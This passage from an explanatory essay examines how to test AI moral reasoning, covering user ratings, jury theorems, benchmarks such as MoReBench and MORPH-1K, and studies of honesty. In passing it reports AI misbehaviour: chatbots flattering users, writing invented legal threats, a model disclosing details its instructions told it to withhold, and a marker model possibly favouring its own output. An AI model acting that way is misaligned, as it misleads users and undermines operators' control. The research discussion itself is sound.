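Another model might match people on everything, including the preference for saving high-status people, except that it shows no preference between saving humans and saving pets. Its distance would be only 0.58, so it would get the better score.

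A model could agree with the crowd because its training data included reports of the Moral Machine results, which newspapers covered around the world. Takemoto argues that models could not have memorised the answers because there are too many possible scenarios, but a model could apply the reported results to scenarios it has never seen. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so some of the improvement with size could be better recall of the study.

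A model's score also depends on how researchers ask. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that models' choices changed substantially when researchers assigned them different personas, with political orientation having the largest effect, so a single score describes a model in only one role. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) raises the concern that a prompt beginning "You know the Trolley Problem" may trigger a trained response to a famous puzzle instead of reasoning about the lives at stake, so the study also tried a version that described the situation without naming it. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), another trolley study, argues that most analyses record only a model's choice and ignore whether its reasons make sense.

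Such problems are easier to spot when researchers explain why their test measures what they say it does. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of language model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks included such an explanation.

The forced choice has also returned in tests of language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found in early tests that models often refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas, and attributed this to safety training. Takemoto could score only replies that clearly chose one of the two outcomes. Some refusals may be automatic and involve no moral thought. But a model's reply that a car should not choose between people by gender matches the answer 97.9% of Bigman and Gray's participants gave when they were allowed to, and this method cannot count it.

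## When is human judgement good evidence about ethics?

A defender of ratings can reply that there is nothing better to check them against. The experiments on flattery relied on the judgement of Reddit forum members to count the agreeable chatbot as wrong. People also write the answer key for every ethics benchmark, and the German commission on self-driving cars relied on its members' opinions. On this view, a critic who rejects users' judgement only replaces it with someone else's.

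We have to rely on human judgement about ethics, since nobody has an instrument that detects wrongness directly. But some judgements are better evidence than others. A referee and a striker both rely on their eyes to decide whether there was a foul. Even without knowing whether there was one, we trust the referee more, because the striker wants the penalty.

### Theories that make approval part of rightness

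Some philosophers think approval is more than evidence of what is right. According to ideal-observer theories, an act is right because an observer in suitable conditions would approve of it. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* discusses a demanding version that Roderick Firth proposed in 1952. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, and Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would partly describe God. Ben-Moshe objects that we can't tell what such a being would think or why its verdicts should bind us.

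Ben-Moshe prefers an older version, which he builds from Adam Smith's work. Smith thought we approve of people's feelings when we imagine ourselves in their situation and feel the same. But he distinguished being approved of from deserving approval. The people who judge us may not know the facts, or may have a stake in the matter. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we learn to imagine how a well-informed and impartial spectator would see us. Ben-Moshe adds a step, because a whole society can share a bias. Slaveholders might judge one another fairly and knowledgeably while ignoring the people they enslaved, so the spectator has to consider everyone the action affects.

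A man who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for saying he was right to ignore his brother's calls has a stake in the answer and may know only his own side. Participants in the blind comparisons are better placed to judge because they have no stake in other people's dilemmas. But they aren't fully informed either, because they haven't seen what the same system would have told the brother.

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, is about what people can justify to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". Nobody can reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens them if every alternative would burden somebody else more. Under a principle that let landlords scare tenants out with invented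 legal threats, a tenant could lose her home because of a lie, whereas banning such threats would only require the landlord to write an honest letter. The tenant can therefore reasonably reject the principle, whether or not the landlord gives the AI's threatening letter a thumbs-up.

Averaging ratings also fits contractualism badly. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one at a time, and generally don't let many people's small objections outweigh one person's serious objection. In an average rating, 9,999 mildly pleased users outweigh one person whom the AI's advice ruined.

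In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality depends on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He bases the theory on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles, and people can overlook their reasons. Gerald Gaus, another philosopher in this tradition, gives more weight to what people actually value. He holds that each citizen must have enough reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule. Scanlon objects that one person who thinks the needy don't deserve help could then veto a duty to help them. Even on Gaus's view, we would have to work out what follows from a person's values, which we can't learn from a click on a rating button.

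### How thermometers outgrew touch

A test that starts from fallible judgement can become more reliable than that judgement. Cronbach and Meehl used the history of the thermometer to show this. People first got the idea of temperature because some things feel hotter than others, and the expansion of mercury turned out to be related to how hot things felt. Observers also agreed closely when they read the thermometer, and they used it to find regularities they had missed by touch, such as that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Finally, physicists developed a theory of moving particles that explained why heat makes mercury expand. Touch now plays only a minor part in judging temperature, and if a feverish person says a warm room is freezing, we believe the thermometer.

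Cronbach and Meehl thought something similar had happened with intelligence tests. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have looked for what was misleading the teachers or holding back the child's work.

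User ratings could be a starting point for better tests. Researchers might begin with cases that nearly everyone judges the same way, then develop tests of whether a system is consistent, reports facts honestly and considers people outside the conversation. If those tests agreed with one another and predicted harm better than ratings did, researchers could reasonably trust them over the ratings when the two conflicted.

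Early thermometers also disagreed with one another. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, gives his figures for mercury, alcohol and water thermometers. All three read 0 at one fixed point and 100 at the other, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. People couldn't tell by touch which was right, because nobody can feel whether something is exactly halfway between freezing and boiling. Similarly, two tests of an AI's ethics might agree that robbery is wrong and that a lie to protect a surprise party is fine, but still rank systems differently on harder cases.

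### Can moral judgement correct itself?

Some parts of ethics already allow this kind of correction. If users think a chatbot is honest but it misreports the contents of a file, checking the file shows that they are mistaken. Controversial moral questions are harder, and Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare them with face recognition. Developers can test a system on blurred photographs of Barack Obama because they know who is in them. If it fails to recognise Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, even in clear photographs, they know not to rely on it for him. With a disputed moral question, nobody can check whether it is a hard case of a kind the system can judge, like a blurred photograph of Obama, or a kind it can't judge, like a photograph of Rudd.

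Philosophers have a method for improving their judgements, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They compare general principles with their considered judgements about cases, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (Richter, 2026) gives the example of a health service that could save money by denying expensive treatment to elderly people. A principle of maximising total benefit may support this, but it conflicts with the judgement that people deserve equal respect at any age, so one of them has to change. Scanlon stresses that considered judgements are what seems true to us on reflection, which may differ from common opinion. He adds that we may have to give up even those that seemed clearly true.

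Reflective equilibrium can therefore correct a first reaction, as the thermometer corrected touch. But two careful people may start from different judgements and end up with different principles, and ethics has nothing like a melting point to check those principles against. Scanlon allows that some moral questions may have no definite answer. There is also a limit to how far we would trust a moral test over our own judgement. We would reject a test that gave high marks to a system that recommended torture for entertainment, however well its results fitted together.

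Alexandrova and Haybron argue in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* that balancing many kinds of evidence is defensible in principle, but that well-being researchers in practice focus narrowly on statistical tests and avoid theory. Tests of AI ethics could fail in the same way, correlating well with one another while leaving out something important, such as fairness to people outside the conversation.

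### When is the majority right?

One argument for ratings is that a large group can be more reliable than any of its members. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and the votes are independent, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as it grows. For 101 voters, the probability that at least 51 are right is

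P = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from 101. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, so asking more people makes things worse.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) review this theorem and its successors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. They warn that people who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they may share evidence, concepts or surroundings. In a study of AI advice, all the raters read the same text, so a persuasive bad argument in it may mislead many of them separately.

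Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where something misleads everyone. Their average accuracy is still 60%, and we can assume their remaining errors are independent.

| How often each rater is right | How often a majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|
| 60%, independently | 98% |
| 55%, independently | 84% |
| 45%, independently | 16% |
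| 60% on average, with shared errors on a quarter of questions | 75% |

In the last row, the majority is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. The majority of a million raters would still be right only 75% of the time. The size of the majority doesn't help identify the misleading questions, because about 70% of raters agree with each other on both kinds.

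The theorem also assumes that the correct answer doesn't depend on the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this doesn't require moral facts independent of all human beings. A standard that a society has already worked out would be enough. But someone who thinks an answer is right simply because most raters choose it can't use the theorem, since on that view the majority is never wrong.

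Schuster and Kilov apply this to systems that learn from crowds. Researchers have cited Condorcet to explain how a system trained on many people's labels can outperform those people, and the same could happen with moral judgements if people erred in different directions. But if most people in a society wrongly believed that it was right to endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because their culture glorified youth, the system would learn the error too. Schuster and Kilov claim only that a reasonable person could think this belief is wrong, not that it is, and that such a person would have no reason to defer to the system.

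### Whose judgement should count?

If having many judges doesn't guarantee a good verdict, choosing better ones may help. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. This is plausible, particularly for avoiding errors such as relying on a principle without noticing what else it would permit.

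It is much harder to show that a given philosopher judges well. Schuster and Kilov note that philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality itself. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it, but ethicists have no equivalent test. An early advice program called MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts, but couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. As Richter reports, the philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that when someone disagrees with you about a moral question, you may have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are.

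Philosophers also disagree about what an expert would be like. Richter contrasts Singer's theorist with John McDowell's virtuous person, who notices what matters in a situation without being able to reduce it to rules. An experienced nurse might fit that description better than a professor. The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. This suggests asking experts for their reasons as well as their verdicts, so that other people can check them. A bare choice, such as the one the ethics experts made between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's, doesn't reveal the reasons behind it.

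These arguments don't settle whether ethicists judge better than other people, and nobody can measure their accuracy directly without an answer key. But we can still find reasons to discount a judge, as with the striker. Whatever the right answer is, someone is a less reliable judge if they don't know the facts, have a stake in the outcome, or reverse their verdict when only the names change.

In the landlord's case, a housing lawyer could tell that the legal threats were false, which an ethicist might miss. The lawyer would have no special authority on whether a truthful but frightening letter was cruel. The tenant knows what it was like to receive the letter, and could mention a sick child whom the landlord left out. But she has a stake too, and might object to a fair demand for unpaid rent. Her complaint is evidence of a burden that other people need to weigh. The landlord knows whether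 the letter did what he wanted, so his rating is good evidence of how useful it was to him and of very little else.

A panel could include all of these people, though adding members doesn't always help. If one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are right 55% of the time, a majority of the three is right only about 70% of the time, assuming they judge independently. Yet a majority of 101 independent judges who are each right 55% of the time would be right 84% of the time, more often than the best judge alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that people with varied backgrounds are less likely to share errors, and that discussion lets people learn what the others know. For a panel judging AI advice, recruiting people from both sides of a dispute may therefore help more than recruiting another thousand satisfied users.

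### Accepting a decision you think is wrong

Even if we could identify moral experts, they shouldn't necessarily decide for everybody. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge better than others, but rejects rule by experts because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and because the people they excluded could rightly object.

Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons for accepting an AI's answer to a moral question. One is that the answer is probably right, and the other is that it came from a fair political procedure. People accept an election result for the second reason even when their candidate loses. This reason matters when reasonable people disagree, as they do about whether a self-driving car should spare the young over the old. A company that imposed its own answer on millions of people would be high-handed even if the answer were right.

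User ratings lack much of what makes a vote legitimate, even though any user can give one. Schuster and Kilov imagine a public divided over whether past drug abuse should affect someone's place on the waiting list for an organ transplant. In a referendum, people could debate the rule before voting on it and would know what their votes meant. If a system instead learned from their verdicts on individual patients, they wouldn't know what rule it would learn or how their answers had affected it. Chatbot users are in the same position, and people who never use the product have no say.

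Developers can consult the public more openly. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They mostly agreed, but two groups were divided over questions such as whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Schuster and Kilov think even this isn't enough, because participants can't foresee how training will turn the principles into behaviour. That standard may be too strict, since voters often can't foresee how officials will apply a law either. But officials have to answer for their decisions, and Schuster and Kilov suggest similar accountability for AI, through indirect democratic oversight and a duty to give reasons that people can challenge.

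As with preferences about self-driving cars, public support for a chatbot's rules is at best indirect evidence that the rules are right.

### What ratings are good for

Users are the best source on some questions, such as whether a chatbot made them feel respected. Their answers will vary with place and culture. Smith remarked that manners considered highly polite in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, so local users are better judges of tone than a committee in another country. But flattery can also make people feel respected, so the feeling doesn't prove that they were. Richter points out that good friends and teachers don't approve of all our ideas, and worries that an AI adviser that mainly affirms its users will deprive them of the resistance they need to develop critical judgement.

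Ratings can also show whether people find an explanation easy to understand, though asking them to repeat it in their own words would be a better check. They can show whether people would put up with a system, if the sample includes the people its decisions affect. A hospital that wants an AI to help explain treatment choices needs to know whether patients find it cold or confusing, because even excellent advice does little good if patients stop listening.

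Finally, ordinary people are good at noticing gross failures. Schuster and Kilov report that Delphi called genocide "okay" if it created jobs, and people don't need training in philosophy to see what is wrong with that. Individual complaints are more useful than the average rating for finding such failures. Suppose a chatbot makes an appalling remark in one of every 10,000 conversations, and 2% of the users who see one report it. Ten million conversations would contain 1,000 such remarks and produce 20 reports. Those conversations would barely affect the average rating, but a developer who read the 20 reports would know there was a problem.

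## How can an AI's moral reasoning be tested without asking whether people like it?

An AI's verdict on the landlord's letter should depend on whether the threats were true, not on the landlord's name. Researchers can check whether it does without asking anyone if they liked the answer.

In February 2026 Haas and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a plan in *Nature* for testing AI moral reasoning. It begins with the facsimile problem, the risk that a model only imitates moral reasoning. A model may score well on a famous dilemma just by recalling it. Psychologists designed many of the published tests to find human biases, and models have different weaknesses. According to UAB Reporter, the paper describes models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

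Two other difficulties would remain even if models had never seen the tests. One is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations bear on a moral question and affect one another. For example, the price of a gift rarely matters morally, but it matters a lot if the recipient is a judge about to hear the giver's case. The other is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, so a single answer key would be wrong for some people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes pluralism as a problem within the models too, since they can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without having a stable one. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing pluralism may take an international effort to write separate tests for different cultures.

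### A case with the details swapped

The plan combines adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases to expose an AI that only imitates moral reasoning, with confirmatory tests, which gather evidence that an AI's answers come from the right considerations. One of the paper's examples is artificial insemination within a family. *Moral evaluations*, a set of class slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a pair of such cases. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents.

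A model that relies on resemblance might condemn both, because the clinic version also contains a father, his son's wife and a pregnancy, and so looks like a story about incest. A tester could start from the secret version and add further changes:

| Change to the secret version | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
| Give everyone different names | It stays critical |
| Move the events from summer to spring | It stays critical |
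| Use a clinic, with everyone's informed consent | It becomes much milder |
| Use a clinic, but deceive the husband | It stays critical because of the deception |

The last change would expose a model that approves of anything involving a licensed clinic. A model that condemned all five versions would still score 80%, so the tester should count the set as passed only if the model gets every answer right. A model that flipped a coin each time would pass one set in 32.

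Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a case requires less moral agreement than marking each answer right or wrong. For example, a husband might consent to donor conception in one version and be deceived about it in the other. Some people object to all donor conception and would reject the expected answer that the first version is acceptable, but they could still agree that deceiving the husband makes things worse.

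### Scoring five skills

In 2025 Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could work out which details of a case mattered. They thought published cases made much of this unnecessary, because writers leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" that make the moral problem obvious.

The first experiment used 12 published cases. Six language models and 22 people recruited online had to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and judged which was better on each of the five skills. No model did significantly worse than the human writers on any skill, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

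For the second experiment, the team took unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language and bury the important facts among irrelevant details, and asked an expert to choose 12 of the stories. They also recruited 12 professional philosophers to write answers and used the answers from nine of them. This time, 586 people compared the answers.

Kilov and colleagues reported each writer's skill on a scale that works like the scores in a preference model, so we can convert the differences between writers into percentages. The table shows how often people would say each writer identified the relevant features better than the non-expert did.

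| Writer | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

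Claude and Gemini also did worse than non-experts at weighing the features of the new cases. But no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information.

The new cases were noisier than the old ones, and the models could not have seen them before. The drop may therefore reflect trouble with irrelevant detail, or the loss of an advantage from having learned the published cases. Another study supports the second explanation. When Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, models' ratings matched people's ratings significantly less well. Under either explanation, the published cases had made the models look better than they were.

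### Does asking about skills avoid the problem with ratings?

People still scored the answers in both of Kilov's experiments, but they judged specific skills, such as which answer better identified what matters, rather than which answer they preferred. An answer could therefore win on one skill and lose on another. Llama 3.3, for instance, beat the human writers at reaching clear conclusions about the published cases but not at weighing the features.

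A halo effect could still influence all five judgements, and the team acknowledges that differences in style may have affected them. Raters also agreed only somewhat more than they would have by chance. On average, about 73% of them chose the more popular answer, but if eight people chose by flipping coins, the more popular answer would get about 64% on average.

The philosophers' results are harder to interpret. The philosophers may have been no better than other people at analysing everyday quarrels, or the raters may not have recognised better analysis. Without an independent measure of skill, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

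A rubric makes the standard more explicit by listing things a good answer should do, such as mentioning the tenant's interests. A marker checks the answer against each item. Markers who find an answer cold can still see that it mentions the tenant, and anyone who disagrees with the rubric can say which item is wrong. The largest test of this kind is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 moral dilemmas. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that experts wrote 23,018 criteria for it, about 23 per dilemma. Models met 77.5% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those on logical reasoning. A reader who mainly wanted inoffensive advice might not have noticed the weak reasoning.

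But a low score can also come from flaws in the test. Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that a good answer selects the considerations it needs rather than trying to mention everything on a philosopher's list. They also found that 44% of the human-written rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. In RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), twelve leading models scored poorly at laying out the steps of a moral argument, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of this came from the required output format and the task's framing.

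Zhu and Lazar's own evidence has a weakness too. When models wrote rubrics, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0% of what the human-written ones contained, and those of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model, covered 86.2%. In their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas, GPT-5.4 covered 68.2% and Llama only 53.5%. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models know what matters morally. It could also mean that writing a long list of plausible considerations is easy, in which case the task is weak evidence of which model reasons well.

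### When another model does the marking

MoReBench uses a language model to mark answers because people would take a very long time to check thousands of them against 23 criteria each. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that this is circular, because the marker needs moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, to judge whether another model has it. If models tend to overlook the same people, the marker won't detect when an answer leaves them out.

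An AI model used as a marker may also favour its own work. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to help count the considerations that appeared only in a model's rubric or only in the human one. Across 11 models, there were 2.26 times as many found only in the model's rubric as only in the human one. For GPT-5.4's own rubrics the ratio was 4.44, and the next highest was 2.88, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may have written the most thorough rubrics, and a second method had to confirm every item, but using a marker from another developer would have removed the doubt about whether GPT-5.4 favoured its own.

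The risk depends on what the marker has to decide. Checking whether an answer mentions the tenant is nearly a factual task, and a person can review a sample of the marker's decisions. But the marker needs moral judgment to decide whether the answer gives the tenant's interests enough weight, and that is the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Going back to human markers may not solve this, because some now use AI. Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which language models contributed to up to 45% of the responses to a survey.

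### Testing moral sensitivity by adding noise

The same team therefore designed MORPH-1K, a test that needs no marker. It has 1,000 short moral cases. Each model lists the morally relevant features of a case, then does so again after the researchers add something irrelevant, such as an emotional story, extra details or an unrelated chat. A separate program turns both lists into strings of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how similar they are, with 1 meaning identical. If the additions really are irrelevant, a morally sensitive model's two lists should have nearly the same meaning.

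The eight models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, had average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.61 for lists from two unrelated cases. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, often scored near or below 0.61, so the test can detect at least some failures. Noise often changed how many features the models listed, but apparently not what the lists were broadly about.

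This result is more favourable than the one from 2025, and these models are newer and had time to reason before answering. But being more alike than lists about two unrelated cases is an easy standard to meet. Suppose a model lists ten features of the landlord's case, then leaves out the tenant's sick child after some noise is added. If the other nine features match at 0.95 and the missing one at 0.50, the average is still 0.905, even though the missing feature might matter more than everything else on the list.

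Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a stable list doesn't prove a model is sensitive to morally relevant details. A model that gave the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score. Testers could catch that model by including changes that *should* alter the list, as in the sperm donation case.

### Stable verdicts and correct ones

Models' decisions seem less stable than their lists. Libert and colleagues put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs, each involving a choice between two defensible actions. In one, the model must decide whether to intervene in a developing chemical leak or wait for legal review. The researchers worded each situation in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of stakes.

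In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by 99 percentage points. GPT-5.4 shifted by up to 97 points, and Mistral Large, the steadiest model, by up to 46. Good results in one job didn't carry over to the others. On an overall score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for answering a bank customer's questions about data policies.

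These results are compatible with those from MORPH-1K. A model may list the same considerations every time but weigh them slightly differently, which can reverse the decision when two options are nearly balanced. Libert and colleagues chose situations meant to be balanced, so their figures probably overstate how often rewording would change an easy decision.

A model can also be too consistent. As the bank's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had instructions to refer customers to an online policy, but it nearly always disclosed the details instead. It did so even when the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Libert and colleagues caught this because they had included versions in which everyone involved wanted the same thing and the model had permission to do it. These versions have a correct answer that people with different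 moral views should be able to accept. The team still warns that training models to do well on its score might produce rigid rule-followers.

### Can a model rank wrongs?

Someone who weighs moral values should be able to rank wrongs by how bad they are. If lying is worse than gossiping, and gossiping is worse than being late, then lying should be worse than being late. This property is called transitivity, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have it.

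They illustrate a failure with a model choosing between three military targets. Hitting A would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B would destroy an ally's tank, and hitting C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If *w* is the wrongness of each option, then

*w*(A) > *w*(B) > *w*(C) > *w*(A),

which would make A worse than itself. No set of numbers fits, so the model can't have been comparing the options on a single scale of wrongness, even if it gave a sensible reason for each choice.

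In the test, five models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash) compared violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, in all 21 possible pairs. The team used six sets of examples and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's choices at least half the time on every pair. In eight sets, it matched them at least 90% of the time on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the 50% threshold and six meeting the 90% threshold.

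The choices were far from random, since flipping a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries. But some of the consistency may come from the order of the options rather than from moral reasoning. If the principles always appear in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and reversing the order will reverse the ranking. Something close to this happened with Grok in one set. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

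Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. The example in the table shows how this can happen, giving the probability that a model judges the first option worse.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
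| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both sets contain a cycle, in opposite directions, but their average gives a consistent ranking of A, B, C. A researcher who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the model followed a hierarchy of values.

The team turned reasoning off and read each model's choice from the probabilities it gave to its first word, so models that think before answering may do better. Passing also wouldn't prove competence, because a model that ranked wrongs by the length of their descriptions would be perfectly transitive.

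### From matching verdicts to being reasonable

Most research on models' moral reasoning has used none of these tests. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025.

| What the papers examined | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Whether verdicts matched a reference standard, such as people's answers | 52 |
| The model's justifications | 33 |
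| Whether verdicts were consistent | 28 |
| Whether verdicts were reasonable, even if they didn't match the reference | 10 |
| Whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |

*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that existing tests mostly check whether models share human values and seldom check whether they can apply a moral principle correctly.

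Snoswell and colleagues object to matching because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, and combining their answers can produce contradictions. Suppose three people judge the landlord's letter. The first thinks it was wrong because it threatened the tenant. The second agrees that it was threatening but sees nothing wrong with that. The third thinks threats are wrong but that this letter wasn't one. Two of the three say the letter was threatening, two say threats are wrong, and two say the letter was not wrong, so a model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

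One proposal is to judge a model as we judge one another, by whether it is reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range and can give adequate reasons for them. It also treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. By this standard, two models could both pass while disagreeing about whether a self-driving car should spare the young.

Testing still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as acceptable. But people who disagree about the best answer can often agree that some answers are unacceptable, such as Delphi's approval of genocide if it created jobs. The consistency requirement is also more useful alongside the other three, because a model that consistently gave terrible advice would fail on its verdicts.

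A test should also establish whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict, which none of the 69 papers did. One simple check would be to remove the fact the model cites. If it calls the letter wrong because the tenant's child was ill, and its verdict is just as harsh when there is no child, the illness probably wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

### Is competence necessary if performance is reliable?

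For a narrow task, a company can reasonably care only whether a model's answers are good, not how it reaches them. We trust calculators without believing that they understand arithmetic. If a model only sorts complaints about neighbours into urgent and non-urgent, the company can test it on a large random sample of real complaints and measure how often it is wrong.

The argument weakens as the range of use grows. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers in all 1,000 test cases. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 3,000 bad answers. The calculation also only holds if the test cases are a random sample of what users will ask, which is impossible to guarantee for a general chatbot because users keep finding new things to ask.

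Haas and colleagues therefore argue that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". If a model condemns the secret pregnancy because of the deception, and not just because it has learned which stories people condemn, we have some reason to expect it to object to deception in a case nobody has thought of. But the argument depends on showing competence, and so far the evidence for competence is also a record of answers to a limited number of cases. A company deciding whether to let a model help allocate organ transplants would need to test both competence and performance, and could reasonably give more weight to the model's record on real transplant cases than to its ranking of seven moral principles.

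## How can an AI's conduct be tested?

A chatbot that can explain why invented legal threats are wrong may still write them when a landlord asks. To find out whether it will, researchers have to give it the opportunity. Psychologists tested children this way a century ago.

### What children knew and what they did

Between 1928 and 1930 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published studies in which they gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, the researchers collected pupils' quiz answers and secretly recorded them, then returned the papers with a key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. Comparing the marked papers with the record revealed any answers the pupils had changed. In another test, pupils had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very good score meant the child had peeped. Other tests let children exaggerate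 their athletic results or keep coins that came with a puzzle.

The correlation between any two honesty tests averaged about 0.23, so a child's behaviour on one test accounted for only about 5% of the variation on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

Later researchers found more consistency in the same data. In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the most reliable tests and found that a single factor accounted for 35–43% of the variation in their scores. Combining tests also gives a more reliable measure, because any one short test is noisy. If tests correlate at 0.23 on average, the formula for alpha implies that the total of five tests should correlate at 0.60 with the total of five similar ones, and that for sets of ten the correlation should be 0.75. A school could therefore predict fairly well which children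 would cheat most over a year, and still have little idea whether a particular child would keep the coins tomorrow. An AI developer has to worry about both average conduct and individual acts, since one seriously bad act can outweigh a good average.

Hartshorne and May, in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, also examined what children knew about morality and compared their standards with their behaviour. Children who knew more tended to behave better, but the relationship was modest. Intelligence may explain part of this relationship, because a bright child is likely to know the approved answers and has less need to copy from an answer key.

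The researchers' tests of helpfulness correlated with one another at only about 0.20, but in 1983 Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley pointed out that a combination of five such tests correlated at 0.61 with children's reputations among their teachers and classmates. Peer ratings did much worse in Kelley and Krey's study, where the other measure was a single word-association test. So other people's opinions can be decent evidence of conduct, at least when those people have watched someone for months and have sometimes needed that person's help. Someone who rates a chatbot after ten minutes has seen far less, and usually only how it treats them.

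### Stated values and choices

Models also describe themselves in ways that don't match what they do, as the comparison of 25 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour found.

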